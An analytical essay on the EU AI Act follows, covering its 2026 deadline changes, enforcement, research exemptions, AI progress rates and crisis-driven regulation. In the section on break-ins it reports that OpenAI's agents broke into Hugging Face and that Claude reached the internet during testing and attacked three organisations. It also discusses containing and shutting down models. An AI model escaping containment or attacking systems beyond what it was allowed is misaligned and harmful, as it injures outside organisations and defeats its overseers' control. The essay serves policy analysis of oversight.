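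Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that the EU chose binding rules while governments elsewhere mostly issued guidelines. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. All these developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open ones. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must normally also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of California's. The systemic risks include loss of control, as well as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

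Most of these are process rules. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has also been able to restrict a model in the European market or have it recalled, a substantive power of the kind that California and New York gave up.

Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 a law written ahead of the danger would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act supports the second claim, since it missed the models that soon mattered most. But when ChatGPT appeared, European lawmakers already had a bill in progress and needed only about a year to agree on what to add, while the US Congress had no such bill. Correcting an early law that has the wrong focus may be easier than starting without one.

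### The deadlines that moved in 2026

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
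| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Governments and companies both asked for more time. According to the IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, Poland suggested a pause at a ministers' meeting in June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, requested a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models (Euronews, 2025).

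The Commission at first refused a delay, but that November it proposed one for the high-risk rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied.

The official reason for the amendment, given in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, is that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to check compliance. The Council of the EU's press release on the amendment, *Artificial Intelligence*, also mentions competitiveness. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), attributes Europe's wider retreat from AI safety to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth.

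The Next Web reports that Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after Brussels fined Google $1 billion in July 2026. The Council had already approved the postponement in June, so that threat came too late to influence its decision, though any earlier threats could have.

The companies asked to postpone both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models, but only the high-risk rules, whose standards were missing, were delayed. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes a code of practice and Commission guidelines for general-purpose models that came out shortly before those duties applied. Industry pressure may have helped to delay the high-risk rules, but the late standards fit this pattern better, and neither delayed the rules for frontier AI.

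Lawmakers also used the amendment to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban was due to apply in December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. It was probably easier to agree on a ban because these images were already widespread and nobody had to forecast the harm.

### The break-ins and the research exemption

The Act's first serious test came from the accidents of summer 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July, two days before its powers under the Act took effect.

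The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

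However, both break-ins happened during tests, which the Act may exempt. Its *Recital 25* excludes models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, and states that the rules should not apply to product research and testing before the product goes on the market or into service. If that covers the agents' tests, the Commission may have no case over the break-ins themselves.

The Commission rejects that reading. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes its statement that a developer's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", which it says begins with the main training run. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways the Act could cover models that companies use only internally. For example, a company that uses a model to work on its own software may have put it into service without selling it. The scientific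 exemption might not apply, because research would no longer be the model's only purpose. Pistillo's employer, Apollo Research, concedes that such models are "not obviously" covered, whereas California's SB 53 expressly mentions internal use.

The facts also complicate both sides' arguments. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that OpenAI's technical report attributes the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in to an internal research model. That helps OpenAI if the model was purely for research. But the testing exemption in Article 2(8) of the Act does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. OpenAI can answer that it never meant them to, and that the article concerns tests a company plans.

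The EU AI Act was written as a product-safety law, centred on when a product goes on sale. In 2021 a model in a laboratory could do little harm to anyone outside it, but the agents of 2026 could. Progress had therefore moved part of the danger to a stage before sale. The law may not cover that stage, although it would be odd if a developer could escape the duty to control a model by failing to contain it.

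Even after a win for the Commission, recalling a model would do nothing if the developer had never released it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that developers can also say they have shut the model down and are using another. He suggested that regulators could require limits on internet access until a developer fixes its safety problems.

### Sixty-four months of progress

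April 2021 to August 2026 is 64 months. METR first estimated that the time horizon of AI models, the length of task they complete half the time, doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would double about nine times in 64 months, a 512-fold increase. More recent data suggest that it doubles about every four months, which would give 16 doublings, a 65,536-fold increase.

Comparing two models gives a rough check. GPT-4's time horizon was four minutes in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra's was reportedly a working week in September 2026. That 600-fold rise is a little over nine doublings in 42 months, or one every four and a half months. The total for the whole 64 months therefore probably falls between the two estimates, though any exact figure is doubtful because METR has difficulty measuring long horizons.

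Carbon dioxide rose from about 337 parts per million in 1979, the year of Charney's report, to about 401 in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement. That is an increase of 19 percent, or a quarter of a doubling, in 36 years. Negotiators could have updated a 1979 climate treaty for 2015 by changing a few numbers, while the AI Act's drafters had to add a new category of technology after less than three years.

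The thousandsfold growth in AI time horizons shows how quickly a law's assumptions about the technology go out of date, but it doesn't mean that AI became thousands of times more harmful. On Charney's estimate, a 19 percent rise in carbon dioxide, or a quarter of a doubling, eventually warms the planet by about 0.75°C, but there is no similar way to convert time horizons into harm. Going from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of a few minutes took several doublings and endangered hardly anyone, while a single later doubling might let a model carry out an attack it had always failed to finish. Carbon dioxide also keeps warming the planet for centuries after its release, whereas a developer can switch off a dangerous model, provided that nobody has copied it.

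Other measures of AI ability rose as fast. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, just before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, a month after enforcement began, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version.

The Act does have ways to keep up. The Commission can change the computing threshold without a new law, and the code of practice is easier to revise than a regulation. But the postponed rules for hiring and border control will start 16 months late, enough time for four more doublings at the faster rate.

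### The record of the forecasters

Lawmakers could write better rules in advance if they knew what was coming. But predicted dates for advances in AI have often been much too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. More recently, the predicted dates have been too late. In a 2022 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047.

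In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies were at $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September.

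Eighteen months is a short record, and the misses aren't independent, since one unexpected speed-up would make nearly everyone wrong at once. Test scores and revenue are also easier to predict than catastrophes. Even so, the record is a reason not to dismiss company leaders' forecasts just because they have something to sell. Amodei's September warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months can be checked between March and September 2027.

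### The case for slower effects

AI models can improve quickly while the economy changes slowly. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Wilkinson and colleagues cite as the most conservative voice, expects AI to raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by only about 0.5 percent over ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the largest economic effects will take decades, because adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

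If they are right, lawmakers have time to regulate hiring software and medical AI in the ordinary way, and postponing the EU's high-risk rules by a year or so does limited damage. The argument is much weaker for accidents at AI developers. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face before most businesses had access to anything like them, so slow adoption would not have prevented the break-in. Criminals can also hack with AI without the slow reorganization that a factory needs. The rules for frontier models would therefore be urgent even if Acemoglu were exactly right about productivity.

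### What speed does to the climate explanations

Evidence arrives much sooner in AI than it did on climate. Results from tests of whether models could help someone make a biological weapon went from reassuring to worrying in little more than a year. People who demand proof can therefore get an answer within a year or two, but the answer will be about models that developers have already replaced. Faster progress also makes waiting for that answer more harmful, because in the earlier calculation a government that waits can then prevent less of the harm.

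A short timetable probably helps a concentrated interest such as industry, because companies already have lawyers, lobbyists and money, while unpaid campaigners need time to find members and money. The exception is when a rich donor pays for the other side, as happened in the 2026 elections.

Party sorting should have less time to develop on AI. The partisan gap on global warming took about eleven years to open. But by September 2026, about three years after most voters first heard of the issue, the parties were already more than half as far apart on the speed of AI development as they were on global warming. If Congress votes in 2027, it may do so before the parties settle into opposite camps, but that could be much harder by 2030.

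Rapid AI progress makes national security a bigger obstacle, because even a short pause looks risky when a rival can catch up in months. It also makes the lack of substitutes a bigger obstacle. Solar power had more than four decades to become cheap, but by the time LawZero's first guardrail appears, the models it is supposed to guard will have changed again.

Politicians in 1988 could expect to leave office long before the worst warming, so they faced the costs of climate policy but would not be in office to take credit for the benefits. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If the warnings about AI are right, much of the harm could come before then, and voters would know whom to blame. This gives leaders a selfish reason to act that they lacked on climate. But it applies only to leaders who believe the warnings, and the gains from an investment boom also arrive within their terms.

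### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis makes the harm from inaction too great to accept. Their Chatham House paper compares three past disasters. The 2008 financial crisis led to tougher rules for banks worldwide. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which disrupted British hospitals, led to better defences in Britain but few international rules. COVID-19 killed millions of people but led to few lasting international arrangements.

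They draw four conditions for success from these cases. The harm should affect all the major powers alike, its cause should be clear, institutions able to respond should already exist, and someone should have the recognised authority to decide quickly. COVID-19 did not meet most of these conditions, because governments disputed its origin and distrusted each other's experts. They also count climate among the failures, partly because countries' interests diverge.

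The summer's break-ins were too small to count as a global crisis, but they fit the point about institutions. The Commission had an office with legal powers and sent formal requests within months, while Washington had no such law and got a voluntary accord. But Europe passed the Act before any AI disaster. ChatGPT had startled lawmakers without hurting many people, which suggests that a shock can be enough to prompt regulation. Anthropic's Mythos, which the Resources essay calls a warning shot, similarly helped inspire the White House's draft order on reviewing models.

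Rules can also come slowly after a real disaster. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a treaty requiring them to report nuclear accidents to each other. They did not adopt the more demanding treaty, on the safety of the power stations themselves, until 1994, and it entered into force in 1996. At its present pace, AI would change greatly in the decade between the accident and the second treaty's entry into force.

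Relying on a crisis to prompt action is riskier still if the first large one might be irreversible. Suppose one in ten serious AI accidents is irreversible. A government that acts after the first serious accident takes a 10 percent chance of being too late. If it needs three accidents before it acts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and someone who thinks irreversible accidents are impossible would put it at zero. But the share could also rise as models become more capable, which would make the second or third accident more likely to be irreversible than the first.

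Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare by drafting treaties, agreeing on methods for shutting models down, and giving public safety institutes formal emergency powers. Most of this is cheap and would help after an accident that the world survives. To prevent an irreversible accident, a government needs rules already in force while developers train and test their models, and the EU's research exemption makes it unclear whether the Act covers that stage.
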